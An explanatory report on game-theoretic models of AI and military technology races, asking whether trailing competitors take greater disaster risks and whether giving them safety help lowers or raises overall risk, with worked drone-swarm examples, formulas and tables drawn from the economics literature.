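# Risk-taking by the trailing side in AI races, and whether to give it safety help

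## Leaders, laggards and the cost of safety

In a technology race, companies or states compete to be first with a technology that gives the winner a lasting advantage. Economists have formally modeled such races since the late 1970s, at first to study patents. Models of races in artificial intelligence (AI) add a danger that is absent from patent races. A competitor that deploys a system too early may cause an accident or lose control of the system, harming its rivals as well as itself. This report calls such an event a *disaster*. The *leader* is the competitor with more technical capability at a given moment, the *laggard* is the one with less, and the *gap* is the difference in capability between them.

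Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard can be more reckless than the leader, even though the leader has more powerful systems. If the rivals are bitter enough enemies and the laggard is not hopelessly far behind, it deploys technology it does not yet understand, and the chance of disaster falls once it catches up. A later laboratory study makes a similar claim in its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

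If that is right, giving the laggard *assurance methods*, which are techniques for testing, evaluating and verifying that a system behaves as intended, could reduce the risk, but it may also make the laggard more competitive. The laggard may deploy systems that it would otherwise have held back, and some of what it learns may make its systems better as well as safer (a *capability spillover*). The gap then shrinks, and the leader has a reason to hurry. *Safety help*, meaning any transfer that makes safety easier for the recipient to achieve, could therefore lower the total risk or raise it.

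In a military example, two hostile states are each developing a swarm of armed drones that can coordinate and pick targets without an operator. Neither has finished testing how its swarm behaves when it is jammed or when it meets the other side's swarm. The state that fields a working swarm first could force the other to back down in a crisis. But a swarm that mistakes a patrol for an attack could start a war that neither government wanted.

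### What a race model contains

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. More caution therefore lowers a team's chance of winning. This is the *safety-performance tradeoff*, in which a more capable or earlier deployment carries a higher chance of disaster.

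The tradeoff matters more when the teams are closer in skill. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. This rarely changes the result if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.5, it guarantees that the team beats any rival that keeps all of its precautions.

Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states over time. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up one level. It can wait, or it can deploy a version of the technology up to the limit of its knowledge. The chance of disaster depends on how close to that limit it goes. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so it benefits from waiting, provided its rival does not get there first.

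Suppose the basic version of the swarm navigates by itself but needs an operator's approval for each strike, while the advanced version selects its own targets. The leader, at level 2, knows more than it needs to field a swarm with the basic version's performance. For the laggard, at level 1, the basic version is the most it can build. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, a deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, and a deployment one step below the limit does so 1 percent of the time. With those numbers, the laggard's basic swarm is eleven times as likely to cause a disaster as the leader's equivalent. Stafford and colleagues chose the numbers to show a pattern and did not estimate them from real weapons, but the pattern illustrates why laggards are a concern, since they have to operate closer to the limit of their knowledge to get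 the same performance.

Whether the trailing side wants to trade safety for speed depends on *enmity*, written *e*, which measures how bad it is to lose to the rival. Losing is as good as winning when *e* is 0 and as bad as the disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues give a team 1 for winning, 1 − *e* for losing and 0 for a disaster. Stafford and colleagues use 0, −*e* and −1, which is the same scale moved down by one. A state with an enmity of 0.3, facing certain defeat, would accept up to a 30 percent chance of disaster if it were sure to win otherwise. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might. They restrict *e* to values below 1, so both rivals always prefer losing to the disaster.

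Models also differ over who can cause the disaster, and this assumption matters more than it seems to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner can, while in Stafford and colleagues' either state can, whenever it deploys. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), a catastrophe at any AI laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake in the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger depends only on the most advanced system in existence and how far it has outrun progress in safety, so a firm that is behind adds nothing to the danger until it draws level. In the equilibrium where the firms show restraint, the follower races at full speed, while the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of progress in safety. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly assumes that only the leader's technology determines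 whether disaster strikes.

Assuming that only the most advanced system is dangerous makes sense for loss of control over the world's most powerful AI. The assumption fits drone swarms poorly, because an untested swarm can start a war whether or not someone else has a better one. For military systems, it is more plausible that each side creates its own risk.

Some disasters fall mainly on whoever took the risk. For example, a drone swarm that crashes on its own side's airfields does little or no harm to the enemy. Stafford and colleagues analysed a version of their model with such private harms and found the same general patterns, except that a state no longer has a reason to deploy early just to prevent its rival's accident.

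### Gambling for resurrection

The idea that a losing side has little to lose predates AI races. Economists and political scientists call it *gambling for resurrection* when a side takes a risky option because the safe one would almost certainly lead to defeat.

The simplest version comes from banking. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth only 90. If it invests safely, its owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurer covers the missing 10. If it instead puts everything into a venture that returns 150 with a probability of 10 percent and 70 otherwise, the average value of its assets falls to 78. The owners should still want the venture, because they collect 50 if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. Their average payoff rises from 0 to 5, while the insurer's expected bill rises from 10 to 27.

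American savings and loan associations, which took insured deposits and made home loans, gave economists the real case in the 1980s. In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) described economically insolvent "zombie" associations that the federal insurer and Congress had failed to deal with. Many of the associations failed and the government paid, as Akerlof and Romer recount in *Looting*.

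Downs and Rocke (1994) applied the phrase to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. They started from the fact that a head of state knows far more about a foreign intervention than the citizens who have to judge it. A leader who expects to lose office over a failing war has a personal reason to prolong it, because a late recovery might save their job. A worse defeat would kill many more of the country's people, but the leader would lose only the job they already expected to lose.

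In AI races, as in these stories, there is a limit to how much a side loses by being defeated. If the laggard's rival is about to field a decisive swarm, the laggard gets −*e* whether it waits or rushes out its own swarm and the swarm simply doesn't work, so that kind of failure leaves it no worse off than waiting.

The owners of the insolvent bank should accept any gamble with some chance of a payout, since no outcome can leave them worse off. A laggard differs because it can cause a disaster, such as a nuclear war, that leaves it worse off than losing the race would. It has to weigh its chance of winning against its chance of disaster, so its choice depends on both enmity and the quality of its weapon. The closer enmity (*e*) is to 1, the more the laggard's position resembles that of the bank's owners.

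The race models also assume that a state acts as a single decision-maker, which Downs and Rocke give a reason to doubt. A government that expects to fall if its country loses the race may accept risks that the country as a whole would refuse. This would make real laggards more inclined to gamble than the models imply.

Some evidence from banking points the other way. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) studied financially distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. These banks mostly became more cautious. They slowed their lending, issued new shares and cut dividends. They did so to a similar extent in both periods although regulation differed a great deal, so Ben-David and colleagues think regulation was not the only cause. The result does not refute Kane's argument about zombie banks, because distressed banks are not always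 insolvent, and owners who might still save their bank have something to lose. But it does make it unsafe to infer that a trailing competitor will gamble merely because it has a motive to.

Safety help can make a laggard bolder through *risk compensation*, in which people take more risk because an activity has become less likely to cause harm. This differs from the *moral hazard* created by deposit insurance, in which a decision-maker takes more risk because somebody else bears the harm. Assurance methods could therefore make the laggard bolder even if nobody else would cover its losses in a drone war.

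### Three ways to make safety cheaper

*Safety cost* is what a competitor gives up in performance, time or money to reach a given level of safety. Writers on AI often call it a safety tax or an "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a burden of computing and time that slows development. These terms combine quantities that one family of race models treats separately. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a competitor that follows safety procedures incurs a cost *c*, and one that ignores them develops *s* times as fast, with *s* greater than 1. (Armstrong and colleagues use *c* and *s* for different quantities.) In a companion model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), *p*ᵣ is the probability of disaster when a competitor takes no precautions. The model divides the market in proportion to speed, so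 at *s* = 1.5 a careless developer competing with a careful one gets 60 percent of the market if its carelessness isn't caught.

Safety help could lower any of these three numbers, and the recipient would feel each change differently.

*Less danger at the same performance* corresponds to a lower *p*ᵣ. Suppose an outside laboratory gives the laggard a software fix that stops its drones from mistaking civilian radar for an air-defence site. The swarm flies as far and strikes as fast as before but goes wrong less often, and the laggard benefits without spending more on testing. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of AI competition with Trager, draws this as a curve showing the best safety available at each level of performance. A breakthrough raises the curve. A competitor can then keep its old performance and gain the extra safety, or it can move along the new curve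 towards a more capable and riskier system, which is risk compensation.

*Cheaper production of the same safety* corresponds to a lower *c*. A shared simulator that finds the swarm's faults in a week, where field trials took months, is help of this kind. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a formula that shows what the recipient gains. Each competitor divides its computing power between performance and safety, and the safety it achieves is

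$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

Here *X*ₛ is the computing power spent on safety, *p* is the system's performance, and *A* is the productivity of safety work. The exponent α measures how much safety improves with extra computing power. The result *s* is the odds against this competitor causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 10 percent chance that it causes one.

Suppose a better test method doubles *A*, and α is 0.5, a value Jensen and colleagues use in an example. If the laggard keeps its performance and its computing for safety unchanged, its odds of avoiding disaster improve to 18 to 1, and the chance of disaster drops to about 5 percent. It could instead keep the chance of disaster at the old 10 percent and cut its computing for safety to a quarter. The formula doesn't determine which option the laggard will choose, and any computing power it saves can go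 into a faster swarm.

*Less performance lost to safety* corresponds to a lower *s* in *To regulate or not*, because skipping the procedures then gains less speed. For the swarm, it might mean an on-board check that confirms a target in milliseconds instead of an operator who needs half a minute. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, it corresponds to a lower θ, which sets how steeply safety deteriorates as performance rises. With α at 0.5 and θ at 1, a state that doubles its swarm's performance needs four times as much computing power for safety to keep the odds unchanged. With θ at 0.5 it needs twice as much, and with θ at 0 it needs no more than before. Jensen and colleagues also allow negative values, where better performance makes safety easier. They suggest that the tradeoff might be small or absent in the market for self-driving cars, since few people will buy one that is fast and unsafe.

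Real assurance methods often have several of these effects at once. A good simulator, for example, may reveal a fault, save money on trials and show that a slow safeguard is unnecessary.

General inputs such as computing power differ from safety-specific help, even when a donor provides them for safety, because they can also be used to improve performance. Gan points out that a laboratory can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, and that computing power spent on one of these is unavailable for the others. Jensen and colleagues accordingly give the price of computing power its own symbol, separate from *A* and θ. Cheaper computing power lets a state buy more of both safety and performance, and the extra performance can cancel out the extra safety.

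Putting more computing power into both safety and performance can make disaster more or less likely, depending on θ. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that a state quadruples both budgets. Its odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 41 percent if θ is 0.5, but worsen by about 29 percent if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for identical competitors and found that more expensive computing power made the race safer only if θ was greater than α/β, where β is the exponent that turns computing power into performance. They checked this numerically over many parameter values but did not prove it. The same threshold applies in the example above, where it is 1 because both exponents are 0.5, but nobody has measured θ for a drone swarm.

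## When a trailing competitor gambles and when it gives up

Whether to help a laggard depends partly on what it would do without help. It can deploy the system it already has, keep trying to catch up, or leave the race. Stafford and colleagues model the choice between deploying and waiting. Older economic models of research contests explain why some laggards gamble on approaches that are unlikely to work and others quit.

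### Deploying early or waiting for mastery

At the start of each period in Stafford and colleagues' model, each state knows its own knowledge level and its rival's. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to deploy and how advanced a version to use. The race continues to the next period unless there is a victory or a disaster. A swarm can fail without causing a disaster, for example because the enemy has a defence against it or refuses to back down.

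If both states deploy, the one with the more advanced version acts first, and the other acts only if that attempt does not decide the outcome. If the versions are equally advanced, each state is equally likely to act first. If only one state reaches level 3, it is certain to win.

A state has the same chance of moving up a level whether it deploys or waits, and it cannot improve that chance by spending more. The only drawback of waiting is therefore the chance that the rival finishes first.

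A laggard that waits for mastery is likely to lose. Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and both intend to wait. If progress is slow, either state is equally likely to advance next. If the leader advances, it reaches level 3 and wins. If the laggard advances, the two are tied and it has an even chance of winning, so overall it wins about one time in four. Its chances are worse if progress is fast, because the leader may reach level 3 in the same period that the laggard reaches level 2. They are also worse if the leader deploys early, since the race may end before the laggard has learned anything.

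### A one-step test for gambling

A one-step version of the laggard's choice shows what it has to weigh. This is an illustration, much simpler than the theorem that Stafford and colleagues prove. It needs three numbers besides enmity:

- *d* is the chance that deploying now causes a disaster.
- *q* is the chance that deploying now ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster.
- *w* is the laggard's chance of winning if it waits.

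Assume that waiting never leads to a disaster, and that a deployment which settles nothing leaves the laggard where it was.

A laggard that waits loses with probability 1 − *w*, and losing costs it *e*, so its expected payoff is −*e*(1 − *w*). A laggard that deploys has a chance *d* of a disaster, which costs it 1. It also has a chance 1 − *q* that nothing changes, in which case it still expects −*e*(1 − *w*). Victory pays 0. The expected payoff from deploying is therefore −*d* − (1 − *q*)*e*(1 − *w*), and this beats waiting when

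$$d < q\,e\,(1-w)$$

The right-hand side is the loss the laggard expects if it waits, multiplied by the chance that deploying ends the race before that loss occurs.

A laggard with no hope of winning by waiting (*w* = 0) has a basic swarm that would end the race half the time (*q* = 0.5) and cause a disaster 11 percent of the time (*d* = 0.11). Whether it gambles then depends only on its enmity, or how much it minds losing. If its enmity is 0.6, the threshold is 0.30, above the 11 percent risk, so it gambles. If its enmity is 0.2, the threshold is 0.10, below the risk, so it waits.

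A laggard is also less willing to gamble when it could still win by waiting. With an enmity of 0.6, it stops gambling once its chance of winning that way exceeds about 63 percent. An ineffective weapon also discourages gambling. If 11 percent of swarm attempts ended in disaster and just 4 percent in victory, the swarm would end the race only 15 percent of the time. The highest disaster risk the laggard would accept would then fall to 9 percent, so it wouldn't use the swarm.

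The assumption that waiting is free of disaster matters most when the leader is deploying too. Let *x* be the chance that the race ends in a disaster caused by the leader if the laggard waits. The condition becomes

$$d < q\,[\,x + e\,(1-w-x)\,]$$

When *x* is 0.1, the threshold for the laggard with an enmity of 0.2 rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The laggard now gambles because holding back no longer keeps it safe.

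*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes this reasoning further and argues that a catastrophe shared by all players, however large, cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. In the one-step test, it cancels if a race that the laggard ends is no more likely to end in disaster than one it leaves to the leader, that is, when *d*/*q* equals *x*. Even slight enmity is then enough for the laggard to deploy. But a laggard works at the limit of its knowledge, so *d*/*q* will usually be higher than *x* (0.22 against 0.10 in the example), and so the leader's recklessness weakens the laggard's reason for restraint but does not remove it.

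### When catching up makes the race safer

Proposition 2, Stafford and colleagues' main result about laggards, compares how likely the race is to end in disaster in two situations. In the gap, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. In the tie, the laggard has caught up to level 2. Both probabilities include the risk from everything that may still happen before the race finishes.

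Whether the laggard gambles or gives up depends on enmity, *e*, and on its present capability, *q*, which is the chance that its basic version ends the race in a given attempt. As before, *d* is the danger of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge, and *d*′ is the smaller danger of deploying one step below it. The proposition divides races by comparing the product *eq* with 2*d*′ and with a higher threshold, τ.

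The table adds an example calculated from the model's rules, using settings from one of Stafford and colleagues' charts. In these settings, *d* is 0.11, *d*′ is 0.01, the advanced version ends the race 25 percent of the time, and a state has a 1 percent chance of moving up a level in each period. The laggard's capability *q* is 0.14.

| Value of *eq* | More dangerous situation | Enmity in the example | Disaster risk in the gap | Disaster risk in the tie |
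|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above τ | Gap | 0.9 | about 41% | about 7% |
| Above 2*d*′ but not above τ | Tie | 0.15 | about 3% | about 7% |
| 2*d*′ or less | Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys a swarm with an 11 percent chance of ending the race in disaster and only a 3 percent chance of ending it in victory. It takes this gamble because it considers defeat almost as bad as disaster. If it catches up, it can build a swarm that performs equally well with a 1 percent chance of disaster, and it uses that one instead.

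At an enmity of 0.15, catching up has the opposite effect. Neither state deploys while one is behind. Once they are tied, both have a version safe enough to be worth deploying, and both deploy it. Each deployment adds a small risk that was absent when neither state was deploying.

At an enmity of 0.1, the states wait for mastery whether or not they are tied. This boundary follows from the one-step test. If two tied states both wait, each has an even chance of winning (*w* = 0.5), so deploying the safer version is worthwhile only if *d*′ is below half of *eq*.

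Catching up therefore makes the race safer only if both enmity and the laggard's present capability are high enough. Otherwise it increases the risk or leaves it at zero. In the example, risk falls far more when a desperate laggard catches up than it rises when a patient one does. At an enmity of 0.3, the rise almost disappears, because the leader already deploys its safer version while ahead. The sizes of these changes depend on invented numbers, and the proposition establishes only which situation is more dangerous.

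Stafford and colleagues prove that the three-part pattern holds when the danger one step below the limit is low, the danger at the limit is intermediate, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough. These conditions are sufficient, but the pattern may also hold without them. The threshold τ lies between 2*d*′ and *Q* − *d* + *d*′, where *Q* is the chance that the advanced version ends the race.

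The condition on *d*, the danger at the limit, excludes values that are too high or too low. If *d* is too high, even a bitter and capable laggard will not gamble. If it is too low, tied states may use their most advanced versions to act first, and catching up no longer makes the laggard cautious. Numerical calculations suggest that a tie is at least as safe as a gap over a much wider range of settings, if enmity and the laggard's capability are high enough.

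When both dangers are low, the states deploy their most advanced versions throughout the race. The tie is still safer in this case, although nobody becomes more careful, because catching up raises the chance that somebody wins or masters the technology before a disaster happens.

The risks in the proposition are also best cases. A model of this kind can have several equilibria, which are sets of plans that no state would want to abandon on its own. Stafford and colleagues then use the one with the lowest chance of disaster, though they acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. They marked their 2022 draft as preliminary.

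The pattern also holds when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and it mostly holds when even level 3 is dangerous. In that case, a laggard can be one or two levels behind without having already lost. The two-level gap is more dangerous than a one-level gap or a tie when enmity and capability are both high, and it is the safest of the three when either is low.

With three racers, the number of leaders also affects the risk. A race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or capability is relatively low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. Helping one of two laggards catch up may therefore reduce the risk even where helping both would increase it, and vice versa.

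### Betting on a long shot

Economists had already studied risk-taking by trailing companies in races where a failed gamble hurts only the company that took it. In these races, a company chooses between a dependable research project and a long shot.

Suppose a laggard is three steps behind a leader that has stopped improving, and there is one round left. A dependable project would move the laggard forward one step. A long shot would have a 10 percent chance of moving it forward four steps and would otherwise not move it at all. The long shot gains only 0.4 steps on average, but the dependable project would certainly leave the laggard in second place.

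*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safer technology and the laggard the riskier one. Cabral presents the result as a formal version of the intuition from sports that the trailing side has nothing to lose.

A related model in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows where the incentive comes from. Two laboratories with fixed budgets are trying to develop a better superconductor, and each tests one of two ceramics per period. If they test the same ceramic, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The leader therefore wants to test the same ceramic as the laggard, while the laggard wants to test the other one. The leading boat in a two-boat sailing race shadows the boat behind for the same reason.

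Because the leader in this model already gets nearly everything the race can offer, it would lose more if the laggard caught up than it would gain by pulling further ahead. The laggard has little to lose by slipping back and much to gain by drawing level, so it wants the gap to change. If one ceramic is slightly more promising, the leader tests it more often and the laggard tests the other more often. The laggard accepts a lower chance of success to be different from the leader, and on average it falls further behind.

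Cabral's laggard will not accept a much worse ceramic, so if one is much better, both laboratories test it. The argument also depends on there being only two competitors, since a leader with several rivals cannot copy all of them at once.

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004) models two competitors who can choose how widely their relative position swings, but not its average direction. Patient competitors take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

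In a race like Anderson and Cabral's, catching up does not necessarily make the laggard more cautious, whereas it does for the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. This is because Anderson and Cabral treat risk as a wide swing in position, which may favour either side and destroys nothing. Stafford and colleagues define it as a chance of disaster, and a state with more knowledge can reach the same performance with a lower chance of disaster.

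*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* finds that weak contestants should maximise variability and strong ones should minimise it, but that in some contests an intermediate level is best. A weak competitor therefore does not always want the largest gamble available.

### Leaving the race

Other economic models give the laggard a reason to stop trying. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out if the leader can guarantee that it will stay ahead until the end. Even a follower almost as likely to win as the leader will not compete unless it has some chance of overtaking it and becoming the favourite.

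*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models a contest in which competitors must complete two stages of a project and effort costs money. A simplified example shows why a laggard might quit. Suppose a company working at full effort takes a year on average to complete each stage, though the exact time depends on luck, and the prize is worth 2.8 times the cost of a year's full effort.

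If its rival has already completed the first stage, a company still working on that stage has a one-in-four chance of winning. Its expected prize is worth 0.7 years of effort, but it can expect to spend 0.75 years before the race ends, so it should quit. If both companies were still in the first stage, each would have an even chance of winning. The expected prize would be worth 1.4 years of effort and each company could expect to spend 1.25 years, so competing would make sense.

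The waiting laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model also has about a one-in-four chance of winning, but it has no reason to quit. It gives up nothing by staying in the race, and it would still suffer the harm of defeat if it left.

News of a rival's progress can lead a laggard to give up or to try harder. Bimpikis and colleagues describe a *competition effect*, in which news that a rival is ahead discourages the others. They also describe an *encouragement effect*, in which a rival's progress encourages the others because it is evidence that a goal nobody was sure about is achievable. A successful demonstration of the leader's drone swarm could therefore persuade a laggard to give up, or persuade one that had doubted whether swarms work at all to try harder.

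*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) points out that competitors who discover they are far behind may give up, which lowers the risk of disaster. But a state that overestimates its rival may respond to a threat that does not exist by putting too much into capability and too little into safety, which raises the risk.

A trailing competitor that has to pay for its effort doesn't always give up. Hörner (2004) studies two companies that keep innovating in a race with no finish line, in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*. The company that is behind may invest to regain the lead and to keep its rival from getting out of reach. A company that is sufficiently far ahead invests to make its lead last, so competition is not generally fiercest when the two are closest. By contrast, Bimpikis and colleagues describe a 1987 model by Harris and Vickers in which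 the leader works harder than the follower and increases its effort as the gap narrows.

### From gambling to giving up

Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, models both gambling and quitting. Two competitors pay a running cost while they stay in the race. Each can advance at a steady pace or take a risk that makes its progress swing at random, with an average pace that may be slower than the steady one. Only the competitor currently in front can win, and the win comes at an unpredictable moment.

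If the leader and the follower both choose the safe action, the gap between them never narrows, and the follower keeps spending without ever getting into a position to win. The follower therefore takes the risky action whenever it stays in the race, even if its average return is poor. It quits once the gap passes a certain size, so a follower that is very far behind takes no risk at all.

How far the follower can fall behind before it quits depends on the stakes and on how useful the gamble is. A larger prize or a lower running cost keeps it in the race longer. A risky move with a worse average return makes it quit sooner. If the random swings disappear, even a tiny lead makes it quit, because the gamble was its only reason to stay.

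When the leader is likely to win soon, the prize is more valuable relative to the cost of competing, but the follower has less time to catch up. If success comes slowly, speeding it up keeps the follower in the race at larger gaps, but if success already comes quickly, speeding it up further makes the follower quit sooner.

Liu's distant follower quits to avoid running costs, while Anderson and Cabral's keeps gambling because players in their model cannot leave. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose the riskier path. Low spending by a trailing competitor is therefore weak evidence that it is being careful.

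### Why the furthest behind is not always the most reckless

Even in models designed to explain why laggards gamble, the laggard does not always take the largest risks. In Liu's model, the follower quits if it is too far behind, and under some conditions the leader also makes the risky move, to drive out a struggling follower. In Anderson and Cabral's model, both competitors may take risks when the gap between them is small. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard waits if it can tolerate defeat or if its current weapon isn't good enough to win.

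The models in which a laggard drops out mostly concern companies, and a state may find it harder to leave a race. A company that abandons a patent race saves the rest of its research budget for other uses. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing keeps earning profits from the technology it has already built, although a rival that continues may erode them. A state that abandons the swarm race also saves money, but it still faces an enemy that has the swarm.

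Enmity (*e*) affects the decision to quit as well as the decision to gamble. For a state, the value of winning is the value of avoiding defeat, so *e* has the same role as the prize does for a company. The more bitterly a state resents losing, the more it will sacrifice to stay in the race. A bitter state that is far behind may therefore stay in a race that a company in the same position would leave.

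The high costs that make Liu's follower drop out could instead push a state to gamble. Stafford and colleagues leave the cost of effort out of their model, but they note that a state under enough financial strain might deploy early just to end the race. They expect this to be rare because most states would sooner invest in other technologies or sources of advantage. A state that cannot afford to compete in drone swarms, for instance, might spend the money on air defences. Stafford and colleagues also found it hard to name a case in which research alone had imposed unsustainable costs.

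So two laggards at the same distance from the leader may behave in opposite ways. One may have a swarm that could plausibly win, dread its rival's victory, and have no good substitute for the swarm. The other may have a swarm that hardly works and an air-defence programme that would protect it almost as well. The first is more likely to gamble, but a measure of the technological gap alone would not show this.

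## How the laggard's threat makes the leader less careful

A laggard can make a race more dangerous without deploying anything. If it could overtake the leader by dropping its precautions, the leader has a reason to drop some of its own first. Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park report that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, said Germany's potential to catch up pushed them to favour performance over safety. Fear of Germany was probably not the whole explanation, since the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

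### The most safety a leader can afford

Armstrong and colleagues calculate how careful the leader can be when all the teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

Let Δ be the gap and *s* the leader's safety. To win, the laggard has to make up the gap by being less careful, so it needs a safety just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then avoids disaster with a probability of about *s* − Δ. Because a successful win is worth 1, this is also the laggard's expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, the leader avoids disaster with probability *s* and the laggard gets 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader is better for the laggard when

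$$s-\Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader's highest sustainable safety is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

With an enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, the limit on the leader's safety is 0.5. If the leader chooses 0.7, the laggard can win with a safety just under 0.4. Winning is then worth about 0.4 to the laggard and losing is worth 0.28, so it undercuts the leader and wins, with about a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the leader stays at 0.5, the laggard has to go down to 0.2 to win. Winning and losing are then both worth 0.2 to it, so it gains nothing by undercutting.

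If the gap is only 0.2, the leader's limit falls to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The laggard loses the race in both cases and causes no disaster. A leader without rivals would choose total safety, so all of the danger comes from the leader's response to what the laggard could do.

Armstrong and colleagues justify the formula in a few lines and do not discuss their model's other equilibria. The laggard's own safety level doesn't affect it if it loses, so it could set that level to zero. With a gap of 0.3, the leader would then have to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead. Every safety level for the leader between 0.3 and 0.5 is an equilibrium for some choice by the laggard. The lower ones depend on a threat that the laggard would regret if it won, because it would then face near-certain disaster when it could have accepted defeat.

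Trager and his co-authors give a better reason to prefer the upper end. They add luck to the model, so the side with the higher score usually wins, but not always, and find exactly one equilibrium. As luck becomes less important, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches Δ/*e*, and the laggard's approaches 1 − *e* times that amount.

In the formula, lower enmity also raises the leader's limit. At a gap of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the limit from 0.33 to 0.5, as much as widening the gap to 0.3 would with enmity still at 0.6. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a promise by firms to share very large profits from AI. It finds that a promise made before a clear leader has emerged can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better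 off. Hostile states would find this harder, since much of what they fear losing is security, which they cannot easily share.

### Deploying before the laggard causes a disaster

A leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the leader has this motive because either state can cause a disaster that harms both.

Setting the leader's enmity to 0 in the previous section's one-step test isolates this motive, because the leader then doesn't mind losing at all. It should still deploy if the danger of its own deployment is less than *qx*, where *q* is the chance that its deployment ends the race and *x* is the chance that the race will otherwise end in a disaster caused by the laggard. In the earlier example, the leader's safer swarm had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 14 percent chance of ending the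 race, so the leader should deploy it if *x* is above about 7 percent.

The desperate laggard in that example is far more dangerous than this. Under the model's rules, if the leader waited while the laggard kept deploying, the race would end in disaster about 70 percent of the time. When the leader deploys its safer swarm too, the figure falls to the 41 percent given earlier. Pre-emption makes this race safer because the more careful state has a chance to finish it first.

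With these numbers, the leader should deploy if it sees even a one-in-ten chance that the laggard will gamble. If the laggard was going to wait, the leader has created a danger where there was none and weakened the laggard's reason to hold back.

Pre-emption also makes sense only if winning stops the laggard from deploying. Stafford and colleagues assume that victory ends the race. But if a state uses its drone swarm to make a rival back down in one crisis, the rival may still have its own swarm and be more anxious to use it.

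A leader can have other reasons to go early. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the motive is winning the prize. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy prematurely, especially when their technologies are closely correlated. But they also find that a firm may wait to learn from a rival's experiment. A leader that watches the laggard's swarm fail in the field learns something without taking the risk itself, but it is still harmed if the failure starts a war.

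### When rivals know how close they are

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory. It follows, implausibly, that two exactly tied teams (Δ = 0) both abandon all their precautions, even if they hardly mind losing to each other.

Trager and his co-authors remove this feature by varying the race's *decisiveness*, *m*, which measures how much a lead in score improves the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 73 percent of the time when *m* is 5 and about 88 percent when *m* is 10. At a tie, the equilibrium level of safety is 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1, so tied states keep some precautions unless luck has no effect on who wins.

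The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.6, calculated from their model for rivals that know the gap.

| Gap | Decisiveness of 5 | Decisiveness of 10 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 7.5% | 17% | 0% |

In every column, the danger is greatest when the states are tied. Decisiveness steadily increases the danger in a tie, because dropping a precaution then improves a state's chance of winning by more. Its effect at the widest gap is less regular. With some luck involved, a distant laggard has a chance worth competing for, but without luck it gains nothing by being less careful than the leader, so the leader can choose total safety.

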